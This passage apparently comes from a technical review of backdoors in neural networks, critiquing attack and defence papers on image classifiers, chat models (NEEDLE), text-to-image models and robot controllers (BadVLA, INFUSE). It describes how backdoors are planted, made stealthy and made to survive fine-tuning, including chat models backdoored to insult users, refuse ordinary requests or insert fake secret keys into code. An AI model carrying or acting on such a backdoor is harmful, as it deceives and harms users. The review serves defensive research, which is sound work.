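For comparison, Abad and colleagues ran an ordinary targeted attack, which drops the guided search's alignment term and searches only for the target label. At a budget of 32, it did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 combinations of dataset and backdoor that they tested on ResNet18, apparently with a tenth as many steps. For the BadNets backdoor on Tiny ImageNet, for example, it succeeded on 93.2% of images, compared with 89.5% for the guided search. The backdoor direction therefore did not help the search reach the target class at that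 budget.

Abad and colleagues accept that an ordinary attack may reach the target class by a route unrelated to the backdoor, but they say the alignment term rules this out for their own search. However, they measure alignment in the last layer before the head, where the backdoor direction largely coincides with the ordinary route to the target class. Any adversarial example that gets the target label will therefore look fairly well aligned. The guided search did produce higher alignment, but this is expected because it optimises for alignment.

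Their definitions don't settle the question either. At one point they define the backdoor region as all of the feature space that the network assigns to the target class. That region includes every correctly classified image of the target class, so it is true by definition that many inputs can reach it.

Another of their experiments suggests that they were often measuring ordinary vulnerability. They fine-tuned each network on the noise patterns from the guided search, with correct labels, and then searched again. For ResNet18 and a budget of 8, the table compares this second search with the ordinary targeted attack on the same kind of network before any repair.

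| Dataset and backdoor | Ordinary attack, before repair | Guided search, after repair |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 98.2% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Input-Aware | 22.3% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 34.5% | 34.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WaNet | 50.6% | 50.9% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repair left the backdoor region intact. The figures fit equally well with the explanation that a few rounds of training on fixed noise patterns don't make a network resistant to new ones, whether or not it has a backdoor. The Input-Aware row also fits their account poorly. That network had a working backdoor, with an ASR of 88%, yet small perturbations rarely pushed images into its target class, so a network can evidently have a backdoor without being easy to push into the target class.

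Abad and colleagues don't report running the guided search, or the ordinary targeted attack, on a clean network as a control. They trained clean networks only to confirm that the original triggers have no effect on them. A clean network has no backdoor direction for the search to follow, but the search could instead use the direction from the network's average image to the average image of the target class.

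If the search also succeeded on 80% of images in a clean network, the 74% to 87% success rate after BAN would show only that BAN doesn't protect against adversarial examples, which it wasn't designed to do. A rate of 20% in the clean network would mean that most of the repaired network's weakness was left over from the backdoor. Testing several budgets would be more informative than testing one, because the search succeeds on almost any network if the budget is large enough. It would also help to run the search with each of the other nine classes in the repaired network as the target, since a surviving backdoor should make its target class easier to reach than the rest.

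### Evidence from comparisons with clean networks

An older study, *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020), did try its alternative triggers on clean networks. The researchers looked for these triggers without knowing the original or having the training data. They placed a denoiser in front of the poisoned classifier and averaged its predictions over many noisy copies of an image. This makes the classifier harder to fool, so an adversarial change has to be large enough for a person to see. In poisoned classifiers, the adversarially changed images contained patches of strong colour, often the colour of the hidden trigger. A person then cropped out one of these patches, or made a plain square of the same colour, and pasted it onto other images.

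The new patches worked about as well as the original trigger, and sometimes better. A single patch worked on many images, as a trigger usually does. Sun and colleagues also tried the procedure on clean classifiers, and it did not break them.

This is better evidence that triggers other than the attacker's can activate a backdoor, but it supports a narrower claim. The new patches often resembled the old ones in colour, the method works only for patches, and a person has to choose them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their expertise may have biased those choices. They also attacked unrepaired classifiers, so their result doesn't show what survives a repair.

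Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked directly at repaired networks. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored network, and measured how similarly those neurons respond to triggered images in other networks. Let S_D be the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored network at one layer, and S_C the similarity between a clean network and the backdoored one. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" is the average over all layers of

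(S_D − S_C) / (1 − S_C)

A clean network scores 0 and the original backdoored network scores 1. For example, a layer with an S_D of 0.9 and an S_C of 0.5 scores 0.8. In the researchers' experiments, the coefficient stayed high after repairs that had brought the attack success rate close to zero, and they concluded that the backdoors were dormant rather than gone.

Comparing against a clean network makes this a better measure than success at a large budget, but the measure may still exaggerate how much of the backdoor survives. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights and changes them a little, while the clean network learns its weights separately. The repaired network would probably resemble the backdoored one more closely than the clean network does, even if fine-tuning had removed the backdoor completely. A fairer baseline would account for the shared starting weights,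 perhaps by also measuring similarity on untriggered images.

Zhu and colleagues also revived the backdoors by adding the same small change to the original trigger in every image. An attacker can find this change by querying the repaired network, or prepare it in advance on other networks after repairing them in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues report success across nine attacks and eight defences. A single pattern can mislead a clean network too, so the revival is evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the change is smaller than the one needed to mislead a clean network.

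### Spare triggers for later use

An attacker can also plan from the start to use triggers that never appear in training. In *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026), the attacker poisons the data with a single pattern, the anchor, and keeps a family of other patterns to use after the victim has trained the network. The attacker can only poison data, and prepares everything on a stand-in network with separate data.

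The design rests on a simple piece of geometry. Take the average features of images that carry the anchor, and let γ be the target class's lead over its nearest rival at that point. Suppose no class score can change by more than L for each unit of distance in feature space. Moving one unit can then lower the target's score by at most L and raise a rival's by at most L, so the lead shrinks by at most 2L. An image at distance ρ from the anchor's average must get the target label if

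2Lρ < γ

With a lead of 10 and L equal to 1, any image within 5 units is certain to get the target label, whatever its pixels look like. The attacker therefore optimises the anchor so that images carrying it form a tight group deep inside the target class. The other triggers only have to bring images close to that group.

Feng and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the family on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet18 victim and a 1% poison rate. They limited the family to certain variations of the anchor and compared these with variations outside those limits.

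| Triggers at test time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The anchor itself | 99.5% |
| Variations from a trained generator | 97.1% |
| Random variations, kept if their features match the anchor's | 93.5% |
| Evenly spread variations within a bound | 91.4% |
| Random variations, unfiltered | 75.0% |
| Variations outside the allowed set | 10.1% |

Filtering random variations by their features raised the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 18 points, which supports the view that a trigger's internal effect matters more than its exact pattern. But bounding the variations, apparently without checking their features, raised it almost as much. Every successful trigger was a variation on the anchor, so the experiment shows that many variants of the training trigger can activate a backdoor, but not that an unrelated pattern would.

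At a poison rate of 0.5%, the family's average attack success rate was at least 90% in all 25 combinations of five datasets and five architectures, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues don't report how often the trigger family misleads a clean network. They optimise the anchor to push a stand-in network's features into the target class, so, like ShadowPrint's pattern, it may work partly as an adversarial perturbation even without poisoning. Variations outside the allowed set fail, so arbitrary noise isn't enough, but the triggers would have to be tested on a clean network to measure how much the poisoning adds.

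Even so, Lilith is a more practical threat than the guided search, because the attacker doesn't need the victim's weights and can switch to another trigger if the defender blocks one. Feng and colleagues found that the family generally kept a higher ASR against defences that clean up the input than against defences that change how the network represents images, although the second kind often reduced clean accuracy more.

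### Subtracting the shift at run time

If different triggers cause the same shift, a defender could counter the shift and ignore the triggers. Ahlers and colleagues do this in FIRE, which corrects the features of a suspicious input while the network runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Their example is a car approaching a traffic sign with a strange sticker. Detecting the trigger is not enough, because the classifier still has to give the car the right label for the sign.

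FIRE has three ways of estimating the shift b at a given layer:

- If the defender knows the trigger, b is the average of h(x′) − h(x) over pairs of triggered and clean images.
- If the defender has only some triggered inputs and some unrelated clean images, b is the difference between the two groups' average features.
- If the defender blurs a triggered input and alters its colours, the trigger should suffer more than the picture's content. The difference between the features before and after is then mostly the trigger's effect, and b is the average of these differences.

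Without the trigger, FIRE takes the mean of the last two estimates. It then replaces the features h with

h − αb

and lets the rest of the network continue. The strength α is normally 1. Unlike the backdoor direction d, b keeps its length, so the repair takes away an average-sized shift.

Ahlers and colleagues first tested the repair with known triggers, computing b from 100 pairs. The table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that a PreActResNet18 labelled correctly after repair at each of five depths, from just after the first convolution to the last block.

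| Backdoor | Clean accuracy | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.8% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% |
| Blended | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% |
| WaNet | 91.2% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% |
| Input-Aware | 91.3% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% |

The best depth for the repair depends partly on where the trigger starts to shift every image's activations in a similar way, because the repair can't work before that point. A blended picture adds nearly the same pattern to each image, so the shift is nearly the same after the first convolution. A warp moves different edges in different photographs, so a shared shift appears only after the network has combined these early effects into a sign of warping. Input-Aware's patterns vary between images, and they produce a shared shift only after nearly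 all the layers.

Later layers discard the picture's content, so Ahlers and colleagues recommend the earliest depth at which the shift is stable. The best depth for each attack was similar across their datasets and architectures.

With the best depth for each network, the repair came within one percentage point of clean accuracy in ten of 21 cases, though Ahlers and colleagues say more than half. The best result was for BadNets on German traffic signs, where the repaired network labelled 96.5% of triggered images correctly, slightly above its clean accuracy of 96.1%. The worst was for Input-Aware on the same dataset, at 84.1% compared with a clean accuracy of 97.5%. BPP reached 85.0% there, compared with 96.8%.

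A repair at depth 0 is nearly the same as removing the trigger pattern from the image, so the WaNet and Input-Aware results are better evidence for a shared internal direction.

Ahlers and colleagues also tried projection, which moves each image along b until its position in that direction matches the average clean image's. Projection suits a trigger that sets a feature to a fixed value, whereas subtraction suits one that adds a fixed amount. When they estimated b from altered copies of the input, projection helped with BadNets, Blended and FTrojan (which hides its pattern in the image's frequencies), but it could make results worse for Input-Aware and WaNet.

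### When the trigger is unknown

In the more realistic test, a separate detector flags suspicious inputs one at a time, and FIRE improves its estimate of b with each one. It tries the repair at each depth in turn, starting with the earliest, and accepts the first repair that changes the label.

The estimate from a single flagged input is poor, and the formulas show why. Let h be its features, h* the features of its blurred copy, and μ the average features of clean images. The two estimates of the shift are h − μ and h − h*. Subtracting their mean from h leaves

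½μ + ½h*

which is a point halfway between the average clean image and the blurred copy. Much of the information about this particular picture has gone. On CIFAR-10, FIRE labelled between 4% and 29% of first inputs correctly. As more inputs arrive, their differences average out and the common shift remains.

By the tenth flagged input, accuracy was between 42% and 89% across the 21 cases. The lowest figure was for WaNet on traffic signs, where the repair with a known trigger had reached 96.1%. More inputs did not always help, as accuracy for Input-Aware on traffic signs fell from 71.2% on the first input to 61.9% on the tenth.

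By that point FIRE had still beaten ZIP, which cleans the image with a diffusion model, in all 21 cases, and took about 11 to 26 milliseconds per image compared with around 1.4 seconds for ZIP. ShrinkPad, a much simpler method that shrinks the image and pads the border, was faster than FIRE. It was nearly as accurate on several WaNet and BPP backdoors and more accurate in two of the three FTrojan cases, but FIRE recovered more labels overall.

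When a fifth of the flagged CIFAR-10 inputs were clean, average accuracy on triggered inputs at the tenth position fell only from 72.8% to 68.5%. FIRE accepts the first repair that changes the label, so it could turn some correct labels on clean inputs flagged by mistake into wrong ones. Ahlers and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

FIRE does not remove the backdoor, and it protects only inputs that the detector flags. If the alternative triggers cause the same shift as the original, the same subtraction should correct it. Testing FIRE on Lilith's family or on images from the guided search would show whether the triggers share a direction, but none of these studies ran that test.

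### Reconstructing the shift from clean images

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* tries to find how the trigger shifts activations in the last layer before the head, without using any triggered inputs. It assumes that this shift is close to the smallest one that would send every image to the target class.

For each class k, the defender looks for the shortest vector s that satisfies

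(w_k − w_j) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0

for every clean image i and every other class j. In words, adding s must give class k at least as high a score as any rival, on every image. For each rival class, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so a ten-class network has just nine conditions per class. A standard solver can find the exact answer, with no search through pixels.

In the toy network, the first feature separates cats from dogs and the second is the target class's score. The clean cat is at (4, 0.5) and the clean dog is at (−4, 0.5). The shortest vector that sends both to the target class is (0, 3.5), with length 3.5. The shortest that sends both to "cat" is (4, −0.5), with length about 4.03. The target class is slightly easier to reach, and a backdoor should make it much easier.

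The defender scores each class by subtracting the average length from its length and dividing by the standard deviation. The defender treats a class that scores below a threshold as the target. The threshold was −2 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset | Lowest score, clean network | Target class's score, six backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 |
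| Traffic signs | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 |

The method identified the target class every time. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored close to −3, the lowest score possible with ten classes. However, the comparison includes only one clean network per dataset, and the clean Tiny ImageNet network would have failed the test at the threshold used for the other two datasets. The conditions also leave out the head's biases, although a backdoor can work partly by raising the target class's bias.

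Once the defender has the target class's vector s, the repair fine-tunes the network to minimise

L(h, y) + βL(h + s, y)

where L(h, y) is the loss when the head labels the features h and y is the correct label. The network has to classify clean images correctly both as they are and after the shift. A trigger that causes a similar shift should then no longer change the label. The experiments used 5% of the training data, all of it clean, for 50 rounds.

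Across six attacks on ResNet18, the repair reduced the average ASR from 99.7% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, from 99.0% to 2.4% on traffic signs and from 99.8% to 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 percentage points. The highest ASR after repair was 10.9%, for BadNets on CIFAR-10. FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that doesn't estimate the shift, did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 2.0% and higher clean accuracy, but left an ASR of 34.1% on traffic signs.

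The reconstructed vector closely resembled the true average shift, but in this layer the resemblance is weaker support than it seems. The calculation uses only clean features and the head's weights, so it would produce a vector towards any class in any network. The trigger's shift must also lead to the target class, so the two vectors should be similar.

An ablation raises the same doubt about the repair. At each step, the defender used the vector of a random class instead of the target class's. The average ASR still fell to between 3.9% and 4.7% on the three datasets, although one Input-Aware backdoor kept an ASR of 20.2%. Clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was about five points lower than with the right class. Making the network resist shifts towards every class therefore removes most of these triggers' effect, and identifying the target mainly helps preserve accuracy.

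Pruning neurons was much less effective. When the defender used the reconstructed shift to choose which neurons to prune, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 46.0%.

### What the defender has to know

These defences differ most in what they demand of the defender.

| Defence | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correctly labelled triggered images | The trigger and some clean images |
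| FIRE with paired images | The trigger, some clean images and access to activations |
| FIRE on a stream of inputs | A detector that flags triggered inputs, some clean images and access to activations |
| Latent-change reconstruction | The weights and 5% of the training data, known to be clean |
| BAN | The weights and 5% of the training data, known to be clean |
| NAD, as Abad and colleagues ran it | The weights and a teacher network trained on the unpoisoned dataset |

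The methods that work best on paper tend to need the trigger, as does weight orthogonalisation in vision transformers. Trigger inversion in feature space might supply a substitute trigger, but if the search finds a natural weakness of the network instead, the defender will estimate the wrong shift. In this experiment, NAD needs a good network trained on the clean dataset, which is just as demanding a requirement because a defender who already had that network could use it instead.

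FIRE's streaming version doesn't need the trigger, but it depends on a detector, and feature-space triggers are often designed to evade detectors. If the detector misses a triggered input, FIRE neither corrects it nor learns from it. FIRE needs only about ten clean images for most attacks, so the flagged inputs are much harder to obtain than the clean ones.

Latent-change reconstruction has the most realistic requirements, but it assumes that the backdoor has one target class and makes that class unusually easy to reach. It was tested on six attacks, none of which penalises differences between clean and triggered features. Zhong and colleagues' attack does penalise them, and it may not bring the target class any closer to the others. If every class has its own trigger, there may be no class that stands out, which is also a problem for Neural Cleanse. The version that picks random classes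 doesn't have to find the target, so it might still work, with some loss of accuracy.

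## What does the bias look like in language models, image generators and robots?

Neural Cleanse and latent-change reconstruction both look for a class that is unusually easy to reach. Chatbots, image generators and robot controllers have no fixed list of classes, so an attacker can aim for looser outcomes, such as rude answers, slanted pictures or a robot that misses its grasp. The bias can then have a consistent internal direction, meaning the trigger shifts the activations the same way for nearly every input, or a consistent behavioural direction, meaning it changes the output the same way every time. The two are hard to separate in an image classifier, because a shared shift towards the target class produces the target label, but in other models either can occur without the other.

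### One direction per layer in a language model

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* tests the directional account on chat models and uses it to remove their backdoors. The researchers planted three kinds of backdoor in two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The first makes the model answer "You are stupid!", the second makes it refuse ordinary requests, and the third makes it insert a fake secret key into code. The trigger was either a made-up word somewhere in the prompt or an opening line stating the current year. Before any defence, the triggers worked on at least 97.5% of test prompts in each of the 12 backdoored models.

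A language model writes one token at a time, and its layers add to a residual stream like the one in a vision transformer. To estimate the backdoor direction, the defender takes 100 ordinary prompts, makes a triggered copy of each, and has the model answer both sets. At each layer, the defender averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in each set. As in the image models, the defender subtracts the ordinary average from the triggered one. For language models, the defender also removes the part of this difference that lies along the ordinary average, and the result gives that layer's backdoor direction d.

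The simplest repair is the weight orthogonalisation that worked in vision transformers. When the researchers applied it to layers 12 to 34 of the models with the insult backdoor and the made-up trigger word, the ASR fell from 100% to 5.5% on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen. This is good evidence that one direction captures most of the behaviour at each layer. But the edit removes 23 separately estimated directions, one per layer, so calling the backdoor "a single direction" slightly overstates the result.

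What these directions represent is less clear, because the averages mix the effect of the trigger with the effect of the words the model is writing. The model writes an insult after the trigger and a helpful answer without it, so part of d must be the difference between insulting and helpful text. The researchers translated each direction into the words it most promotes. The results included "stupid" and "idiot" for the insult backdoor, "KEY" and "SECRET" for the code backdoor, and fragments of the trigger word.

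They also estimated d from the last token of the prompt alone, before the model had written anything. Removing that direction left the ASR at 100% on Gemma and 9% on Qwen. So in Gemma, the direction that matters seems to relate more to carrying out the behaviour than to recognising the trigger.

For the refusal backdoor, the researchers took the model's ordinary answer to each prompt and fed it back after both the clean and triggered versions of the prompt, so that only the prompt differed. On Gemma, the trigger's signal was then two to four orders of magnitude weaker than for the insult backdoor, whose trigger moved the activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations. The two attacks differ in other ways, but much of that shift may come from the insult itself.

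### The overlap with refusal

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls this behavior, and that deleting it suppresses refusals. Deleting a backdoor direction can have a similar side effect. In the Gemma model above, doing so raised the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful response by 14 percentage points, from 47.5%.

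To see why, the researchers compared 100 refusals of harmful prompts with 100 answers that complied. The average difference gives a main refusal direction, and three more directions describe how individual pairs differ from that average. The overlap with d is the length of d's projection onto the space spanned by these four directions. The overlap is 0 if d is at right angles to all four and 1 if d lies within that space.

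| Backdoor | Gemma, main direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

These residual streams have roughly 2,500 dimensions, and in a space of that size a random direction would have an overlap of about 0.04 with any four directions. All the figures are higher than that, but the code backdoor's overlap is too low to fit the paper's description of the backdoor direction as "highly correlated" with refusal. The refusal backdoor's overlap is expected, since the attacker's chosen output is a refusal. The insult backdoor's overlap is less obvious, and may arise because a model that insults the user also withholds the answer.

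NEEDLE, the repair that the paper proposes, edits the weights so that a layer can no longer write along d but still writes the same amount along the refusal directions. Let u be the part of d that lies outside the refusal directions. Each output matrix W becomes

W − u(dᵀW) / ‖u‖²

Suppose there is one refusal direction, (1, 0), and d is (0.6, 0.8). A layer that outputs (5, 5) writes 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 units along d. Plain orthogonalisation subtracts 7d and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which cuts the refusal component from 5 to 0.8. NEEDLE subtracts only along u, which is (0, 0.8), and leaves (5, −3.75). This keeps the refusal component at 5 and removes the component along d, since 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0.

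The edit has to be larger, 8.75 units instead of 7. The more d overlaps with refusal, the shorter u becomes and the larger the edit must be. At an overlap of 0.86, the edit is about twice the size of the plain edit.

Editing a layer changes what the later layers receive, so the defender edits the layers in order and, after each one, adds a correction that restores the refusal components on a set of sample prompts. With the insult backdoor on Gemma, preserving only the main refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful responses from 14.0 points to 11.6. Preserving all four directions and adding the corrections reduced it to 5.8.

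### How well the edit works

The table compares the ASR after NEEDLE with the ASR after a simpler repair, fine-tuning the model on 100 triggered prompts paired with ordinary answers. Both methods require knowing the trigger.

| Backdoor and trigger | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, fine-tuning | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 3.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Insult, year | 0.5% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
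| Refusal, word | 0% | 0.5% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal, year | 6.5% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Code, word | 0% | 84.0% | 0% | 85.5% |
| Code, year | 0% | 91.5% | 0% | 90.0% |

NEEDLE has a lower average ASR than fine-tuning, but only because of the code backdoor, where the comparison isn't fair. The researchers trained that backdoor to respond only when the trigger accompanies a request for code. They estimated NEEDLE's directions from coding prompts but fine-tuned on prompts from a general instruction collection, so the fine-tuning seldom, if ever, activated the backdoor it was supposed to remove. On the other two backdoors, fine-tuning usually gave the lower ASR.

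NEEDLE's main advantage over fine-tuning is that it changes the model less. The researchers measured how far each repair shifted the model's next-token probabilities on clean prompts, using KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. NEEDLE averaged 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 for fine-tuning. In the models with a refusal backdoor, fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 12 to 19 percentage points, while NEEDLE raised it by 2 to 9.

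The method aims to leave safety behaviour unchanged, but the edit doesn't always do so. In the Qwen model with the insult backdoor and the year trigger, the rate of harmful responses fell from 57.0% to 28.5%, which is a welcome but unintended change.

NEEDLE also reduced the ASR for the insult backdoor on a larger model, Gemma-3-12B, from 100% to 0.5%. The ASR measures only how often answers contain the attacker's output, so a low ASR doesn't establish that the repaired model answers triggered prompts well. Gemma's activations for triggered prompts did return to about the same position along d as those for ordinary prompts.

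NEEDLE requires the defender to know the trigger and where it goes in the prompt, since both are needed to make the 100 triggered copies. It therefore removes a known backdoor, as does the version of FIRE that works from paired images. The paper acknowledges this limitation and adds that its attacks were synthetic and that none was designed to evade a repair based on representations.

An earlier defence, BEEAR (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), tries to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. As *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* describes it, the defender searches for a shift in the model's embeddings that brings out unwanted responses, then fine-tunes the model to respond safely despite the shift. This is close to trigger inversion in feature space and raises the same question of whether a clean model would also have such a shift. Pushing activations away from refusal makes an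 ordinary chat model more compliant too, so finding a harmful shift doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

Attackers can also use directions to build backdoors. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a behavioural direction into a language model's weights so that a trigger activates it.

### Pictures that obey the prompt

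A prompt leaves most of a picture unspecified, so a text-to-image model has a lot of freedom in what it draws. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors that exploit this freedom. Their triggers are pairs of ordinary words, such as "president" and "writing". When a prompt contains both words, the backdoored model still draws a president writing, but it tends to make him bald and put him in a red tie. A user who asks for a president writing something activates the backdoor without knowing it, and has no reason to complain because the picture matches the prompt.

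Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with 400 poisoned images for each backdoor. They then generated 6,000 pictures per backdoor from 300 varied prompts and had another model check each picture for the attribute. The table shows the share of pictures that had the attribute.

| Trigger words | Attribute | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
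| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 64.6% | 12.0% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 50.2% | 13.5% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 68.8% | 43.9% |
| professor, cinematic | Female professor | 68.5% | 8.6% |
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | 80.8% | 18.2% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 47.4% | 6.9% |

An attack success rate means little here without the clean model's rate for comparison. The backdoors for old diners and female professors both succeeded about 69% of the time, but the first raised the clean model's rate by a factor of 1.6 and the second by a factor of 8. The first increase was smaller because the clean model already drew an old person in 43.9% of the pictures of Chinese people eating. Naseh and colleagues summarize the increase as four- to eightfold, which leaves out the old-diner backdoor, the weakest case.

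Backdoored and clean models differed by at most 0.1 on an automatic score of how well each picture fits its prompt, where typical values were around 20. Comparing pictures with their prompts would therefore miss the backdoor.

The trigger was less precise than intended. The training data included normal pictures for prompts with only one of the two words, to teach the model to respond to the trigger only when both appeared. Even so, with only "professor" or only "cinematic" in the prompt, the backdoored model drew a female professor 48.8% of the time on average, compared with 15.3% for the clean model. This might help a defender, who could notice something odd without guessing both words.

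These backdoors shift the model's behaviour in a consistent direction, at least on average over many pictures. Naseh and colleagues judged the finished pictures, so their results don't show whether the activations also move in a consistent direction.

### Triggers made of meaning

A defender can search for trigger words by testing candidates. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) get around this by using a meaning as the trigger rather than specific words. The meaning combines a subject, an action, an object and a scene, and the attack is designed so that any paraphrase activates the backdoor. Few triggers fit the definition of a feature-space trigger so well, since the paraphrases differ in wording and sentence structure and share mainly their effect inside the model.

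The attacker edits the matrices through which the image-generating part of the model reads the encoded prompt. After the edit, the trigger's meaning produces nearly the same internal values as a different prompt the attacker chose. Another term in the objective keeps the values for fragments of the trigger unchanged, so that part of the meaning isn't enough to activate the backdoor. WaNet's noisy warps serve a similar purpose for images. Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100%, while three detectors that examine prompts and the model's response to them caught between 2% and 25.8% of the triggered prompts.

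The reason paraphrases work is a piece of linear algebra. If c is the encoded prompt, W₀ the original matrix and W the edited one, the edit changes the result by

(W − W₀)c

Two prompts whose encodings are close must therefore get nearly the same shift. Chen and colleagues use this kind of bound to argue that the trigger occupies a region of the space of meanings, and that its effect weakens towards the edge of that region.

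This backdoor does shift internal representations consistently, but it is an easy case for the directional account. Paraphrases of one sentence start close together and end up in the same place, so their shifts could hardly differ. A patch on a photograph is a harder test, because the account requires it to shift images of cats, ships and frogs in the same direction even though they start far apart.

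### A robot that goes astray

A vision-language-action model controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. At each step it outputs seven numbers, which set the movement and rotation of the arm and the state of the gripper. A task can take hundreds of steps.

*BadVLA* (2025) introduced a backdoor for these models that never specifies a wrong action. The attacker controls the training and starts with the perception module, which turns the camera image into features. Let h₀ be the original module and h the one in training. The attacker minimises

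‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² − α‖h(x′) − h(x)‖²

averaged over the training inputs. The left term keeps the features of clean inputs as they were. The minus sign before the other term rewards the module for pushing triggered features away from clean ones, which is the opposite of what the latent penalties on image classifiers do. The attacker then freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on clean data only. Those later layers never see triggered features during training, so when a trigger appears they have to act on inputs unlike any they have learned from.

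The main tests used OpenVLA, an open robot model, on four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. With a small block of pixels as the trigger, the backdoored model completed 95.0% to 96.7% of tasks without the trigger and none with it. A red mug or a red stick in the scene worked nearly as well as the pixel block.

The ASR has a different meaning in these experiments, because any failure counts as a success for the attacker. If the backdoored model completes a share a of tasks with the trigger and b without it, and a clean model completes a₀ and b₀, then

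ASR = (1 − a/a₀) × (b/b₀)

up to a maximum of 100%. A model that reaches for the wrong cup and one that freezes in mid-air would get the same score. By this measure the attack averaged 98.8%. When the researchers left out the term that separates the features, the average fell to 1.2%, so the internal separation is what makes the robot fail.

### A large shift need not be a shared one

Before the attack, the features of clean and triggered inputs had a cosine similarity of 0.98, so they pointed in almost the same direction. Afterwards, the similarity was 0.21, an angle of about 78 degrees. That is a strong internal response to the trigger, but it doesn't establish a shared direction.

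Suppose two clean inputs both have features (5, 0), and the trigger moves one to (1, 5) and the other to (1, −5). Each triggered input has a cosine of about 0.20 with its clean version. The shifts are (−4, 5) and (−4, −5), so their average is (−4, 0). Adding that average to a clean input gives (1, 0), which points in the same direction as before. A steering experiment with the average shift would therefore miss most of what the trigger does. The attacker's objective rewards distance regardless of direction, so these two different shifts would satisfy it as well as one common shift. Telling the two cases apart would require comparing the shifts of different inputs with each other.

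The robot's behaviour has no fixed direction either, which is why *BadVLA* calls the attack untargeted. With the trigger in view, the robot starts along a normal path but soon leaves it, and the errors add up until the arm is in the wrong place and the grasp fails. Even a constant internal shift might not produce a constant error, because each wrong movement changes the next camera image.

BadVLA produces a large measured internal change but has no recognisable target, whereas Naseh and colleagues' image backdoors changed behaviour in a recognisable way without a measured internal direction.

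### Whether the robot backdoor lasts

People who download a robot model usually fine-tune it for their own robot and tasks. *BadVLA* reports that the backdoor survives this fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a different group of LIBERO tasks, the ASR was between 71.2% and 100%.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Inject Once Survive Later*. They planted BadVLA in models before distribution, fine-tuned the models on clean data as a user would, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) with the same formula.

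| Model and setting | Average ASR of BadVLA after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 31.7% |
| π0.5, simulated | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA, physical robot arm | 36.6% |

On one group of tasks, for instance, the fine-tuned OpenVLA completed 92.4% without the trigger and 54.0% with it, while a clean model completed 96.9% without it and 96.2% with it. These four rates give an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.8%. The trigger still lowered the completion rate, but the robot completed more than half of the tasks. The figure for the physical arm is the least certain, because even the clean model completed only 29.3% of the arm's tasks.

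Zhou and colleagues say that BadVLA depends on the attacker having some influence over the user's fine-tuning, which could explain the disagreement. If the perception module stays frozen during fine-tuning, as it does in the attack's own second stage, the later layers keep receiving the separated features. Training the whole model may bring those features back together. Zhou and colleagues' heat maps fit this explanation, since models backdoored with the older attacks they tested no longer focused on the trigger after clean fine-tuning. They designed their own attack, INFUSE, to survive such fine-tuning, and it kept an average attack success rate of 95.3% on OpenVLA.

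### A compact footprint

BadVLA and INFUSE plant their backdoors differently, so anything they have in common inside the model could help a defender. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found two such traces while the robot was running. First, the model divides the camera image into tokens, and Fu and colleagues compute an uncertainty score for each. The score varies across a normal scene but becomes nearly uniform when a trigger is present. Second, tokens around the trigger rank higher in attention in the layers that decide the action.

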